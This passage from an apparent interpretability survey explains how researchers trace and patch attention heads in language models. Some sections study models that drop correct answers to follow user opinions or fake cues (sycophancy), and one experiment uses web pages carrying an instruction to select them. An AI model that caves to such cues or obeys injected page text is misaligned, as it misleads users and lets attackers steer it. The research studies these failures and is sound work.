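One partial remedy is the tuned lens. For each layer, researchers train a linear map (with an added constant) that predicts the final logits from that layer's residual stream. Applying this map to what a head writes, before projecting it, accounts for how later layers usually transform such vectors. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* applied this to Gemma-3-27B, the model in which selecting heads by attention had worked better. It found two heads in layer 11 that the direct projection had missed. The corrected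 score closed much of the gap when many heads were disabled, but did worse than the uncorrected score when few were. Missing linear effects therefore do not fully explain the gap in that model.

The same paper compared direct projection with patching single heads, which also captures all of a head's indirect effects. Both methods placed most of their top ten heads in late layers, but they shared only two of the ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The lists may differ because the scores measure different things, and patching one head can miss an effect that several heads share. Given this disagreement, direct projection is not a reliable way to pick the single most important head.

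### Following credit back through earlier layers

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, try to include the indirect routes without running the model again. Their method, Unpack, starts with one token's logit and works backwards:

1. Each component gets credit equal to its direct contribution to the logit, including the final normalisation's scale.
2. A head's credit goes to its source tokens, in proportion to how much each one contributed along the answer direction.
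3. The credit at each source token goes to the earlier components that produced the head's query, key and value, a third to each.
4. The procedure repeats for those components until all the credit has reached the input tokens.

For heads deeper in the model, the second step uses the head's own write instead of the answer direction. The division is then the same as for the contribution weights described above, except for a safeguard against dividing by very small numbers.

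The third step lets the method separate routing from content. Credit that arrives through a query or key goes to a component that influenced where the head attended, and credit through a value goes to one that supplied content. The split into equal thirds is a convention, though Chen and colleagues report that their results are stable under other splits.

They checked the method on a task that other researchers had already explained by patching. GPT-2 small is given text in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Bob then gives someone a drink, and it has to predict the name mentioned only once, Alice. They started from the receiving heads and ranked the earlier heads by credit on 100 prompts.

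| Earlier heads | Receiving heads | Route | Found | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the repeated name | Copy a name to the output | Query | 100% | 1 |
| Detect a duplicate token | Suppress the repeated name | Value | 95% | 1 |
| Attend to the previous token | Find what followed an earlier occurrence | Key | 98% | 3 |

All three known connections appeared near the top, on the route that the patching experiments had identified. In the first row, a content difference in the suppressing heads would show up as a routing difference in the copying heads. Someone who examined only the copying heads would correctly find that their attention had moved but would miss the cause.

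High credit doesn't imply a causal effect. Components in the model's first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, with or without the task. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the task prompts with matched controls that left out the task. In layers 2 to 6, the components known to matter were credited 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls. The first layer hardly changed, much like a constant bias. This is a strong argument for comparing two runs rather than interpreting the credit in one. But the comparison didn't perfectly separate the known components from the rest, because those in layers 7 and 8 lost only about 15 points, while some of the other components lost up to 19.

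Unpack also keeps attention probabilities and feed-forward activations at their recorded values, so it can divide up what happened in a run but doesn't calculate how a later softmax would respond to a different earlier write.

### Describing the content in features

The measures so far give numbers for content without saying what the content is. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool from Anthropic that describes it with features, the learned directions that the previous section used to explain attention scores. HeadVis divides a head's write into pairs of features, one at the attended token and one at the position that receives the write. If the vector at source token $j$ contains feature $f_n$ with strength $\beta_n$, and $g_m$ is the direction of an output feature, a natural way to write such a term is

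$$A_{ij}\,\beta_n\,f_nW_{OV}\,g_m^\top.$$

One example from Claude 3.5 Haiku is a head that helps with rhyme. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" in an earlier line. The attention score comes from a match between two features for the vowel sound. What the head writes is much simpler. The main feature at the attended token is "current token is a line break", and the main output feature is "say a line break". A head that copies after an exact repetition would write the same thing, so the rhyming head is unusual only in its routing.

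Features also help when the attended token is uninformative. Another head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambian features at the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The later head seemed to respond to a country that didn't fit the rest of the text. The earlier head's output affected the keys here, but it could just as well have changed the values. An attention map labels each column with the token's text, but the vector at that position may contain much else.

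Feature descriptions of single examples don't always generalize. One early-layer head connects the two pieces of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the features suggested that it did so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

### Whether one head is the right unit

The head that connects the pieces of years also joins the pieces of long words, and it attends from one line break to the previous one to help calculate the width of a line. Its queries, keys and writes form separate clusters for these three behaviours. An average over mixed prompts would describe none of them well, so a comparison of two runs should use prompts that elicit the same behaviour.

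A head's output has many dimensions, so the head can write each function along a different direction, and later layers can read them separately. A feed-forward neuron, by contrast, always writes along the same direction, so the rest of the model needs other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies. Luger and colleagues point out that a head may therefore have several functions without sharing any of them with other heads.

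Conversely, one function may be spread over several heads and appear only in the sum of their writes. Suppose two heads write (1, 5) and (1, −5), where the first coordinate is again the answer direction. Each write has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the answer direction, but their sum, (2, 0), lies exactly along it. Measures of length or alignment within one head would mostly describe the second coordinate, which cancels when the model adds the writes.

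Projection on a fixed direction doesn't have this problem, because the scores add up in the same way as the writes do. Each head scores 1 and the sum scores 2. One can also add up the contributions of all heads in a layer for each source token,

$$\sum_h A_{ij}^h\,v_j^hW_O^h,$$

and compare these sums between the runs before looking at single heads. If the sums are the same, changes in individual heads have cancelled as far as the next layer is concerned. Adding up scores doesn't help, however, when a later feed-forward block responds only if two heads have both written to it. The effect then belongs to the pair.

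It is unknown how often this happens in real models. Luger and colleagues suspect that some functions are spread across heads but know of no confirmed example in a large language model. In the LOCOS results, disabling 50 heads together destroyed the model's retrieval, while patching single heads mostly identified different heads. This fits the idea but doesn't prove it, because 50 heads with similar but separate functions could produce the same result.

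Several methods replace heads with smaller learned units, each writing along a single direction. A unit can capture a function spread over several heads, or isolate one function of a head that performs several. But a general operation such as copying writes a different vector for every token it copies, so these methods split it across many units. If twenty units change between two runs, the cause may be a single change in one copying head.

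## Swapping attention patterns or values between two prompts

Activation patching can test, one part of a head at a time, whether the model's answer depends on what the head did. The measures described so far can't show this because they only record what the head did in each run, and later layers may not use a difference between the runs or may cancel it.

### Pattern, value and output patches

The donor is the run that supplies the activations, and the recipient is the run that receives them. If run 1 is the donor and run 2 the recipient, a head in the recipient normally outputs $A_2V_2$. The three patches replace this with

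$$\text{pattern patch: } A_1V_2, \qquad \text{value patch: } A_2V_1, \qquad \text{output patch: } A_1V_1.$$

These patches use the same combinations of attention patterns and values as the algebraic split, but the model continues running from the new head output, so the result includes the effects of all later layers. Two runs of the same model share the output projection, so the head's output can differ only through its attention pattern and values, and the patches cover both.

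The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the donor prompt and save the head's attention probabilities and value vectors.
2. Run the recipient prompt without a patch and record its logit difference.
3. Run the recipient again, replace the chosen part of the head at the positions under study, and recompute the head output.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and measure the new logit difference.
5. Exchange donor and recipient and repeat.

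Researchers often express the result as a recovery. If $m$ is the logit difference,

$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}}-m_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

A recovery of 0 means that the patch had no effect on the logit difference, and 1 means that the recipient now has the donor's. Each hypothesis about the head predicts a different set of results:

| Where the difference arises | Pattern patch | Value patch | Output patch |
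|---|---|---|---|
| In the routing only | Donor's answer | No change | Donor's answer |
| In the values only | No change | Donor's answer | Donor's answer |
| In both, and the effect needs both | Little change | Little change | Donor's answer |
| Outside this head | No change | No change | No change |

Suppose run 1 gives the right answer and run 2 the wrong one. Inserting run 1's attention into run 2 tests whether that attention is enough to correct the answer. Inserting run 2's attention into run 1 tests whether run 1 still answers correctly without its own. The two results can differ because everything else comes from the run being patched.

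If the prompts differ in length, a pattern patch can cover only the matching positions. The attention row may then no longer sum to one, so the researcher has to either rescale it or report the change in the total.

### Two patches that should give different answers

With most pairs of prompts, a successful pattern patch and a successful output patch both produce the donor's answer, so one can compare only how often each succeeds. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, designed pairs for which the two patches should produce different answers.

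Wu and colleagues studied looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. Their small models had two layers with four heads each and passed every input through them six times. An input listed ten connections, each leading from one node to another, then a starting node and a number of steps. The model had to name the node it would reach after that many steps. They then froze the model and trained a linear map, which they call steering, that changes the hidden state before a seventh pass. With this map, the model moves one node beyond its previous answer.

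In the main test, run 1 has reached node C and its list contains the connection C→D, so it answers D. Run 2 has reached node A and its list contains A→B, so it answers B. Run 2's list also contains C→E. A pattern patch from run 1 should make the head in run 2 attend to the connection that starts at C. The values there come from run 2, so the answer should change from B to E. An output patch should carry over the information the head retrieved in run 1, so the answer should change from B to D. Neither run answers E without a patch, so copying run 1's answer could not explain a change to E.

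Wu and colleagues patched one head in the second layer at the answer position. The pattern patch produced E in 77.8% of cases, and the output patch produced D in 80.9%. These percentages are averages over three models, selected because their answers sometimes advanced by one node per pass and sometimes by two. They cover only pairs with three distinct answers in which both unpatched runs were correct, between 3,692 and 4,104 of 5,120 pairs.

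The researchers repeated the test on Ouro-2.6B, a language model that also repeats its layers. They fine-tuned it on sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" and asked it who has the letter after a given number of steps. They patched 16 heads in the fourth pass and kept all 256 pairs.

| Patch into run 2 | B | D | E | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pattern | 37 | 0 | 182 | 37 |
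| Values | 221 | 0 | 24 | 11 |
| Output | 5 | 240 | 7 | 4 |
| Pattern, 16 other heads in the same layers | 251 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Pattern from a different pass | 137 | 3 | 0 | 116 |

The pattern patch produced E in 71% of cases and never produced D, while the output patch produced D in 94%. This is strong evidence that these heads' attention determines which sentence the model uses, and that their values supply the name.

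The values affect the answer, even though the value patch left it at B in 221 cases. The pattern patch and the output patch differ only in which run's values the head uses, and that difference changed the usual answer from E to D. The value patch probably had little effect because of how the pairs were built. The two sets of sentences share seven of their ten transfers, so the transfer that leads to B is usually the same in both runs, and the patch replaces its value vector with a very similar one.

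### Two runs on the same input

Wu and colleagues also patched between a steered and an unsteered run on the same input. The steering map changes the hidden states, so both attention and values can differ between the runs.

In the small models, the researchers swapped the attention patterns of all four second-layer heads at the answer position between the steered and unsteered runs. Steered patterns raised the unsteered run's accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, which restored 37% of the 60.5-point gap between the runs. Unsteered patterns lowered the steered run's accuracy from 99.7% to 68.1%, which removed 52% of the gap. Routing at this position therefore accounted for part of the effect, but the unsteered state also lacked something that the patched attention couldn't supply. Results varied a lot across the three models. In one, patching a single head raised accuracy from 68.3% to 89.4%, close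 to the 93.8% reached by patching all four.

In Ouro, the same kind of patch recovered almost all of the steering effect. Of 256 eight-step questions, the unsteered model answered none correctly, the fully steered model answered 251, and the unsteered model with steered attention patterns answered 248. The unsteered model still answered none when the researchers inserted only the steered values, patterns from an unrelated set of transfers, patterns from the wrong pass, or steered patterns in comparison heads. The steered model also answered none when given unsteered patterns. The researchers selected the 16 heads on separate pairs, so the result isn't an artifact of choosing and testing heads on the same data. However, the result is from a single fine-tuned model, and the researchers don't claim that the pattern patch is equivalent to full steering.

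A further experiment in the small models compared steering that moves the answer forward by one node with steering that moves it forward by two. Both runs began with the same input and hidden state. Replacing all second-layer attention patterns in the one-node run with those from the two-node run raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the share of one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce these specific answers so often.

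### Evidence counts and the values at changed tokens

Attention mattered less in most of Li and colleagues' comparisons using 200-symbol sequences of Bs and Cs. They measured how the logit difference changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, in four orders: Bs first, Cs first, alternating with the excess at the end, and random.

After finding heads that influenced the effect, they patched either the attention pattern or the value side of representative heads at the final position. They used one head for the order with Bs first and groups of three for the others. Their match score is

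$$\text{match}=1-\frac{|\Delta-\Gamma|}{|\Delta|},$$

where $\Delta$ is the original effect of the count and $\Gamma$ is the change that the patch produces. A score of 1 means an exact match. Unlike the recovery defined above, the score falls again if the patch overshoots.

| Order | Change in logit difference | Pattern-only match | Value-side match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
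| Cs first | 1.97 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Alternating | 1.66 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 3.18 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

In three of the four orders, the value-side patch matched the original effect much better. With Cs first, both patches had a substantial effect.

The design of the prompts makes an effect through values likely. When the Bs come first, the two sequences differ only in the middle 100 of their 200 symbols, where one has Cs and the other has Bs. A pattern patch leaves the recipient's symbols in place, while a value patch brings over information about the donor's symbols. The result is good evidence that the head responds to the symbols themselves, but it doesn't show that values generally matter more than attention when models weigh evidence.

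The attention measurements also need care, because they depend on how many of each symbol the prompt contains. With Bs first, the head's attention to B positions rose by 0.42 relative to its attention to C positions, which seems large for a head whose pattern patch had a match of only 0.35. But the second prompt has three times as many Bs, so a head that always spread 0.42 of its attention evenly over the 200 symbols would show the same rise.

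Match scores also can't be read directly as shares of the effect, because 0.35 could mean that the patch produced 35% or 165% of the original change, and 0.88 could mean 88% or 112%. Li and colleagues warn that the two scores don't divide the complete effect into parts. The scores for Cs first are particularly hard to interpret because, in another experiment on this order, replacing the entire outputs of the first three heads selected gave a match of only 0.40, lower than either partial patch in the table. The combined patch may have overshot, or the heads or baselines may have differed between the experiments.

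### Keys, values and one head

Two different prompts usually produce different keys and values at many positions. *When Every Choice Is Correct* confined the difference to one position. In both runs, Qwen3-4B was told to choose an integer from 1 to 30. In one run, the researchers changed the activation of a single feed-forward neuron in layer 29, at the last position before the answer. The unedited model chose 17 and the edited model chose 15.

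Both answers begin with 1, and the researchers removed the edit before the model processed that digit. The edit could therefore affect the second digit only through the keys and values that the model had saved for the earlier position. The log-probability of 7 minus that of 5 fell from 0.390 in the unedited run to −0.030 in the edited run.

Exchanging all the affected keys and values, in layers 30 to 35, transferred the full effect, as expected, since no other saved state differed. Exchanging only those in layers 32 and 33 transferred about 68% of it. Within these two layers, exchanging the values alone transferred about 54%, and exchanging the keys alone about 14%. These two shares add up to almost exactly the joint effect, so the interaction between keys and values was small here.

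Even so, the 14% for keys doesn't measure the effect of routing alone. A key that changes attention in layer 32 also changes that layer's output, which feeds into the next layer's queries. Values can affect later attention in the same way.

The patch moved the measure by a similar amount in both directions but changed the answer in only one. Inserting the edited keys and values from layers 32 and 33 into the unedited run lowered its measure from 0.390 to 0.104, which was not enough to change 17 to 15. Inserting the original ones into the edited run raised its measure from −0.030 to 0.257 and restored 17. The edited run started much closer to the point at which the answer changes, so counting only changed answers would wrongly suggest that the patch worked in one direction and failed in the other.

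To find the head responsible, the researchers made a hybrid of the two runs by putting the original values from layers 32 and 33 into the edited run. They then copied the output of one head in layer 33 from this hybrid into the ordinary edited run. This raised the measure by 0.153 and returned the answer to 17. The increase was about 82% of the effect of copying all the heads in that layer, but only 36% of the original movement. The head was thus the main contributor in its layer, but much of the edit's influence passed through other paths. Copying the other 31 heads together raised the measure by only 0.034, but also returned the answer to 17.

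The experiment provides limited evidence about other prompts. The researchers examined 18 prompts and chose the one on which an edit changed the winning answer. On that prompt, the unedited log-probabilities of the answers 17 and 15 differed by 0.39, compared with a median difference of 19.8 across the set. On a new prompt, the same head moved the measure in the expected direction and accounted for about 28% of the edit's effect, but the model answered 17 in every condition.

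### Attention that changes an answer

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* gives strong evidence of rerouting on natural-language questions. In each of four models, the researchers found one or two heads whose output strongly affected whether the model gave the correct answer or the one the persuasive text argued for. They then took only these heads' attention to the answer choices from the clean run and kept the values from the persuasive run.

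The table compares this pattern patch with replacing the head's whole output. The last two columns give the pattern patch's effect as a share of the output patch's effect.

| Model and head | Pattern patch, percentage points | Output patch, percentage points | Share by probability | Share by logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, layer 17, head 24 | 42.1 | 47.3 | 89% | 95% |
| Gemma-3 12B, layer 29, head 11 | 56.9 | 65.7 | 87% | 94% |
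| OLMo-2 7B, layer 18, head 19 | 27.1 | 36.4 | 74% | 81% |
| Qwen-3 4B, layer 24, head 29 | 19.9 | 28.4 | 70% | 79% |
| Qwen-3 4B, layer 24, head 31 | 28.2 | 36.1 | 78% | 83% |

The first two columns show how much each patch raised the probability of the correct answer. Attention alone accounts for most of the effect in every row, though its share depends on whether we measure probabilities or logits.

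The result fits the head's role, which is largely to copy the option's identity (A, B, C or D) from the vectors at the option tokens. In Llama, passing the average vector for each option through the head's $W_{OV}$ matrix gave a vector whose cosine similarity with the head's usual output for that option was above 0.99. If persuasion leaves the identity information intact, it can still change the head's output by changing which option the head attends to.

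The remaining 5 to 30% may come from values, but the output patch also changes attention outside the answer choices and includes any interaction between attention and values.

A second experiment tested routing more directly. The researchers had found a direction in the keys that largely determines which option the head attends to, and they strengthened this feature at each of the four options in turn. Llama selected the strengthened option 55.7% of the time when the feature was strengthened in the keys, but only 25.0% of the time, the rate expected by chance, when it was strengthened in the values. This is good evidence that the feature works through attention, but weaker evidence about values in general, because persuasion could alter them along another direction.

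In another task, a model had to choose the best of four web pages, one of which contained an instruction to select it. Patching attention in the same Llama head raised the probability of the original choice by 31.9 percentage points, compared with 32.2 for patching the whole output. In Gemma, the increases were 22.9 and 27.6 points.

Besides leaving out near-ties, the researchers kept only cases in which the added text had changed the answer. For Llama, 277 of 1,179 factual question-and-argument pairs qualified. The experiments therefore explain how persuasion works when it succeeds, but may not explain why a model resists it. The researchers also used the same pairs to select the heads and to run the pattern patches. This overlap probably matters little for Llama, where the selected head had an effect of 47.3 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the next head.

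The altered attention originates in earlier layers. The researchers replaced the important names in the persuasive text with anonymous ones, then patched the outputs of earlier attention layers at the option tokens between the two versions, which changed the final answer. Holding the later heads' attention fixed suppressed this change, and copying only their new attention into a fresh run restored much of it. The earlier layers' changes to the content at the option tokens therefore affected the answer mainly by redirecting the later heads' attention.

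*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* forces selected heads to attend to another position, a stronger intervention than copying an attention pattern from another run. This moved the index at which the model reported a change, which supports the view that the report depends on where those heads attend. The result is less informative about how much their natural, more diffuse attention contributed.

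### Why a patch can mislead

Patching only the attention pattern or only the values combines a pattern from one prompt with values from another, which never happens in an ordinary run. Normally, a token's key and value come from the same vector, so the content that attracts attention is related to the content that the head receives. A patch breaks this connection, and later layers may respond to the unusual combination rather than to the information the researcher meant to transfer.

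The Ouro results show how to look for this problem by counting the answers that were none of B, D or E. There were 4 such answers out of 256 without a patch, 37 with the pattern patch, and 116 with attention from the wrong pass. The wrong-pass patch changed many answers without moving them to E. A logit difference between two candidates might miss this damage, so the full answer is worth recording too. Another useful control is to patch from a paraphrase that leads to the same answer. If this patch also changes the behaviour, the original effect may come from a mismatch between the prompts.

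The patching code can also introduce errors. Patching a run with its own activations should change nothing. When Wu and colleagues replaced Ouro's head outputs with identical copies, the logits stayed exactly the same. Recomputing the outputs from the run's own attention patterns corrected none of the 256 answers but changed the logits by up to 0.125, so a patch effect of that size would be unconvincing.

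The fractions recovered by patching the pattern and the values separately also need not add up to one. In the two-token example used for the algebraic split, the score fell by 2.05 from run 1 to run 2. Inserting run 2's attention pattern into run 1 changes the score by −0.30 (15% of the total), and inserting its values changes it by −2.00 (98%), for a sum of 112%. In the opposite direction, the two patches recover 2% and 85%, or about 88% together. The interaction between pattern and values causes both discrepancies, even though nothing after the head has yet affected the result.

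Later layers can make the sum deviate further. Each patch may seem to explain the whole effect if either change alone is enough to alter the answer, or none of it if both changes are needed. The latter happened with answer D in Ouro, where the pattern patch and the value patch each produced D in none of the 256 cases, while the output patch produced it in 240. The contribution of values therefore shouldn't be calculated by subtracting the pattern patch's recovery from 1.

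Patching one head can also change the outputs of later heads and feed-forward blocks. These changes count toward the head's total effect, so two patches that write similar amounts can have very different total effects. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, copying the most influential head in layer 33 changed the attention output by almost the same amount as copying the other 31 heads. Their direct contributions to the preference for 7 over 5 were also nearly equal, at 0.022 and 0.023, but their final effects were 0.153 and 0.034.

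The researchers repeated the patches while holding the outputs of the last two feed-forward blocks at their values from the edited run. The final effects became 0.033 and 0.031, so almost all of the difference between the patches depended on how those blocks responded. On another prompt, the same procedure reversed which patch had the larger effect. The strength of a head's contribution therefore depends partly on the layers after it. Holding later components fixed can separate direct from indirect effects, but it creates another combination that the model would not normally produce.

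Finally, the design of an experiment can guarantee some recoveries. If the only differences between two runs pass through a certain set of head outputs, replacing the entire set must restore the donor's behaviour. Wu and colleagues used such a case as a control. They disrupted a run by replacing its queries, then put back the original outputs of the affected heads. Restoring all of them necessarily repaired every error in both the small models and Ouro. Restoring only some of the heads was more informative. In the small models, restoring the selected head repaired 74.0% of the errors, compared with 0.5% for a comparison head. In Ouro, restoring the selected 16 heads repaired all 249 errors, while restoring 16 others from the same layers repaired none.

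## Comparing two checkpoints of the same model

A head can behave differently in two checkpoints because training changed its own weights or because earlier layers feed it different inputs, and the two causes can look the same. Suppose a head divides its attention between a hint and one other token. The other token's score is always 0, and the hint's score is the strength of a certain feature at the attending position, multiplied by a weight of 1. In the earlier checkpoint the feature is absent, so each token gets half of the attention. In the later checkpoint, earlier layers write the feature with a strength of 2, and the hint's share rises to $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88. The head's weights are the same in both checkpoints, so the increase comes entirely from its input.

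Three interventions help to find the cause. Each puts something from checkpoint 1 into checkpoint 2. Without an intervention, the head in checkpoint 2 writes $A(X_2,W_{QK}^{2})\,X_2W_{OV}^{2}$, where $A(X,W_{QK})$ is the attention pattern that the weights $W_{QK}$ produce from the inputs $X$. The last row leaves out scaling and the mask.

| Intervention on checkpoint 2 | What the head writes |
|---|---|
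| Copy the head's weights | $A(X_2,W_{QK}^{1})\,X_2W_{OV}^{1}$ |
| Swap the attention pattern | $A_1X_2W_{OV}^{2}$ |
| Patch the cached keys and values | $\text{softmax}(q_2K_1^\top)\,V_1W_O^{2}$ |

In the example, copying the weights would leave the hint's share at 0.88, because this test detects only changes in the head itself. Inserting the earlier pattern would lower the share to 0.5, since a pattern swap detects a change in routing whatever its cause.

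### One set of heads for four kinds of cue

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used weight copies and pattern swaps to study why models give up correct answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, a piece of text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. They used four main types:

- a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is B";
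- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model;
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option;
- an earlier example in which the same question has the wrong label.

A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the cued option with it. Susceptibility is the increase in the cued option's probability, so it also includes shifts too small to change the answer.

To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues replaced each head's output at the last prompt token with its output from the uncued prompt, and ranked the heads by how many answers this restored. Patching the top eight heads together on other examples of all four types restored 92% of the answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while patching random sets of eight restored at most 8%. The Llama figure may be slightly too high, because a fifth of its test examples were also used to select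 the heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B the effect was spread across more heads, and patching eight restored only 44%.

The four cue types could still have relied on different heads within each set of eight, so Gupta and colleagues selected heads on three cue types and tested them on the fourth. In Llama and Gemma-2-9B, these heads restored 60% to 98% of the answers, which is strong evidence that the cue types share a mechanism. The most influential heads in Llama and OLMo-2 also have the same layer and head numbers as those that *How LLMs Are Persuaded* found with longer persuasive texts.

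Gupta and colleagues call a head a reader if its strongest attention most often falls on the letter of the cued option, and a writer if patching it restores many answers but it mostly attends elsewhere. The evidence that readers pass information to writers, as the names suggest, is weak. In Gemma-2-2b, the only model in which they tested this, patching three readers restored 17 of 76 answers, but only 1 when the writers' outputs were held fixed. Patching three random heads from the same layers restored 10 answers, and 3 with the writers' outputs held fixed.

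### Copying the base model's weights

Tulu-3-8B is the Llama-3.1-8B base model after three further stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose answers a program can check. If SFT had built cue-following into the reader and writer heads, restoring their weights from before SFT should change how often the model follows a cue.

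Gupta and colleagues copied the query and output weights of three readers and three writers from the base model into the SFT model. On a fixed set of 400 cued prompts, the SFT model chose the cued option 80% of the time with its own weights and 81–82% with the copied ones. Copying base-model weights into the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2b lowered the rate from 100% to 95–99%. Copying one whole attention layer, or the key and value weights that Tulu's heads share with others in their groups, also made little difference.

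To check that the method could have found an effect if there were one, the researchers copied weights from the SFT model into the base model. Copying the feed-forward blocks of the first two layers alone raised the cue-following rate from 21% to 57%, and copying all of layers 0 to 11 raised it to 90%. Copying weights can therefore change this rate, but these copies replaced far more weights than six heads contain, so they don't show how small an effect the main test could have detected.

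The researchers also copied the heads from the aligned models into the base models, but the result is hard to interpret. With the chat template, the Llama base model answered only 3% of the uncued prompts correctly, so it had almost no correct answers to lose.

### How the chat format distorts the comparison

The same problem affects any comparison of how often base and aligned models cave. Aligned models normally receive prompts in a chat format, with special markers around each turn. Most base models have trouble with this format, but both kinds can handle plain text. The table gives the caving rate before and after alignment, and the number of examples that both models answered correctly without the cue.

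| Model | Chat format | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.0% → 62.2% (37) | 69.9% → 62.4% (93) |
| Gemma-2-9b | 2.0% → 37.3% (51) | 70.5% → 25.1% (207) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% → 47.5% (40) | 75.1% → 58.4% (173) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19.4% → 77.4% (31) | 33.1% → 43.0% (142) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.9% → 14.5% (207) | 50.8% → 19.3% (254) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 20.5% → 14.8% (88) | 24.8% → 7.8% (294) |

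In chat format, alignment seems to make four of the six models cave much more. In plain text, two of those four cave significantly less after alignment, Gemma-2-2b shows no clear change, and only OLMo-2 still caves more. OLMo-2's increase is not significant when the researchers score the generated text instead of the option letters' logits.

The base models probably make little use of the question or the cue in chat format, so their near-zero rates there aren't evidence that they resist cues. Comparing attention maps only in chat format would show heads that attend to the cue only after alignment, and a reader could wrongly conclude that alignment had created them. Repeating the comparison in a format that both checkpoints can handle would help avoid this mistake.

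### Changing what the heads receive

If the heads already exist in the base model, something else must activate them in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues, using LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of the full weights. The fine-tuned model chose the cued option on 86–94% of the fixed set of prompts, compared with 80% for the SFT model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Patching the eight heads found earlier in Meta's instruction-tuned Llama reversed 54–73% of the changed answers, while patching random heads reversed at most 3%.

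The base model's rate also rose without any training, from 22% to 69%, when the researchers put eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question. The chat roles seemed to matter more than the text. On 41 examples that the model answered correctly with either version, it caved on 46% when the turns had user and assistant roles, and on none when the same text had no roles. But these examples came from only 11 questions, and the researchers had not planned this comparison.

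Another experiment changed only the input to the later layers. Using prompts without cues, the researchers averaged the difference between the SFT and base models' residual streams at the last position in layer 12. They added this vector to the base model without changing any weights. On 120 new examples, the base model with this vector chose the cued option 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the SFT model and about 17% for the base model with a random vector.

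This is the best evidence that the later heads can follow cues with their original weights if they receive a different input. The vector could not have carried information about a particular cue, because it came from prompts without cues. The modified base model did not fully match the SFT model, though, answering only 40% of the uncued prompts correctly, compared with the SFT model's 79%. More than a third of the test examples also shared a question with an example used to compute the vector.

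### Swapping attention between training stages

The final RL stage made models more susceptible to cues. Gupta and colleagues compared DPO checkpoints with the RL checkpoints trained from them in the Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 pipelines. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of those increases remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The exception was Tulu-3-70B, whose weights changed 45 times less during RL than those of the 8B model. The increases were modest. On one set of suggested answers, ranging from a hesitant guess to a plain opinion, the cue raised the probability of the cued option by about 0.075 more after RL than before in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

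To test whether attention caused this increase, the researchers ran the same prompt through both checkpoints and exchanged the attention patterns of all heads at all positions in six middle layers. These were layers 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo, directly below the first layer with a reader.

The table shows recovery, defined as in the previous section but with susceptibility instead of the logit difference. Each cell gives one number for each direction of the swap, in the same order throughout.

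| What comes from the other checkpoint | Tulu | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the six middle layers | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Patterns in the three reader layers | −0.29, −0.27 | 0.53, 0.52 |
| Patterns in layer 17, with the main writer | 0.68, 0.64 | not applicable |
| Patterns in the middle layers and layer 17 | 0.88, 0.89 | not applicable |
| Queries in the middle layers | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.57, 0.54 |
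| Keys in the middle layers | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.22, 0.24 |
| Values in the middle layers | 0.38, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.28 |

Swapping the middle layers' attention patterns moved susceptibility 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Answers to the uncued questions stayed correct, so the swap had not simply damaged the model. The test used 57 examples in Tulu and 54 in OLMo.

### The controls

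Swapping almost any layers might have changed susceptibility, so the researchers also swapped random sets of layers as controls. They required in advance that the middle layers recover more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control set with no middle or reader layers. OLMo passed, but Tulu failed. Two of Tulu's random sets included layer 17, which holds the main writer head, and recovered between 0.63 and 0.74 of the difference, as much as the middle layers did.

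Gupta and colleagues noticed the role of layer 17 only after seeing these results. They then ran a second round of controls with 20 new random sets of six layers in each model, also excluding the writer layer. Every set moved less than 0.3 of the difference in both directions.

The second wave doesn't reverse the original failure, because the researchers had removed the layer that caused it. It supports the broader claim that attention in the middle layers and the writer layer accounts for the difference, while attention in other layers contributes little. The effects of the middle layers and layer 17 also overlap. Their separate recoveries in Tulu add up to about 1.4, but swapping both recovers less than 0.9. The new patterns in the middle layers may work partly by changing what layer 17 attends to.

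The result for layer 17 also shows that the term "writer" can be misleading. The term refers to a head that attends mostly to tokens other than the cued letter, but swapping only the attention patterns in layer 17 moved about two thirds of the difference.

The swap also worked for two new cue types: an argument for a wrong option and a misleading pattern in earlier examples. Recovery was between 0.48 and 0.78 in the three cases where the checkpoints differed measurably. One Tulu control reached 0.47, which broke another preset rule, but in a later, larger set of controls, 45 of 48 results were below 0.3.

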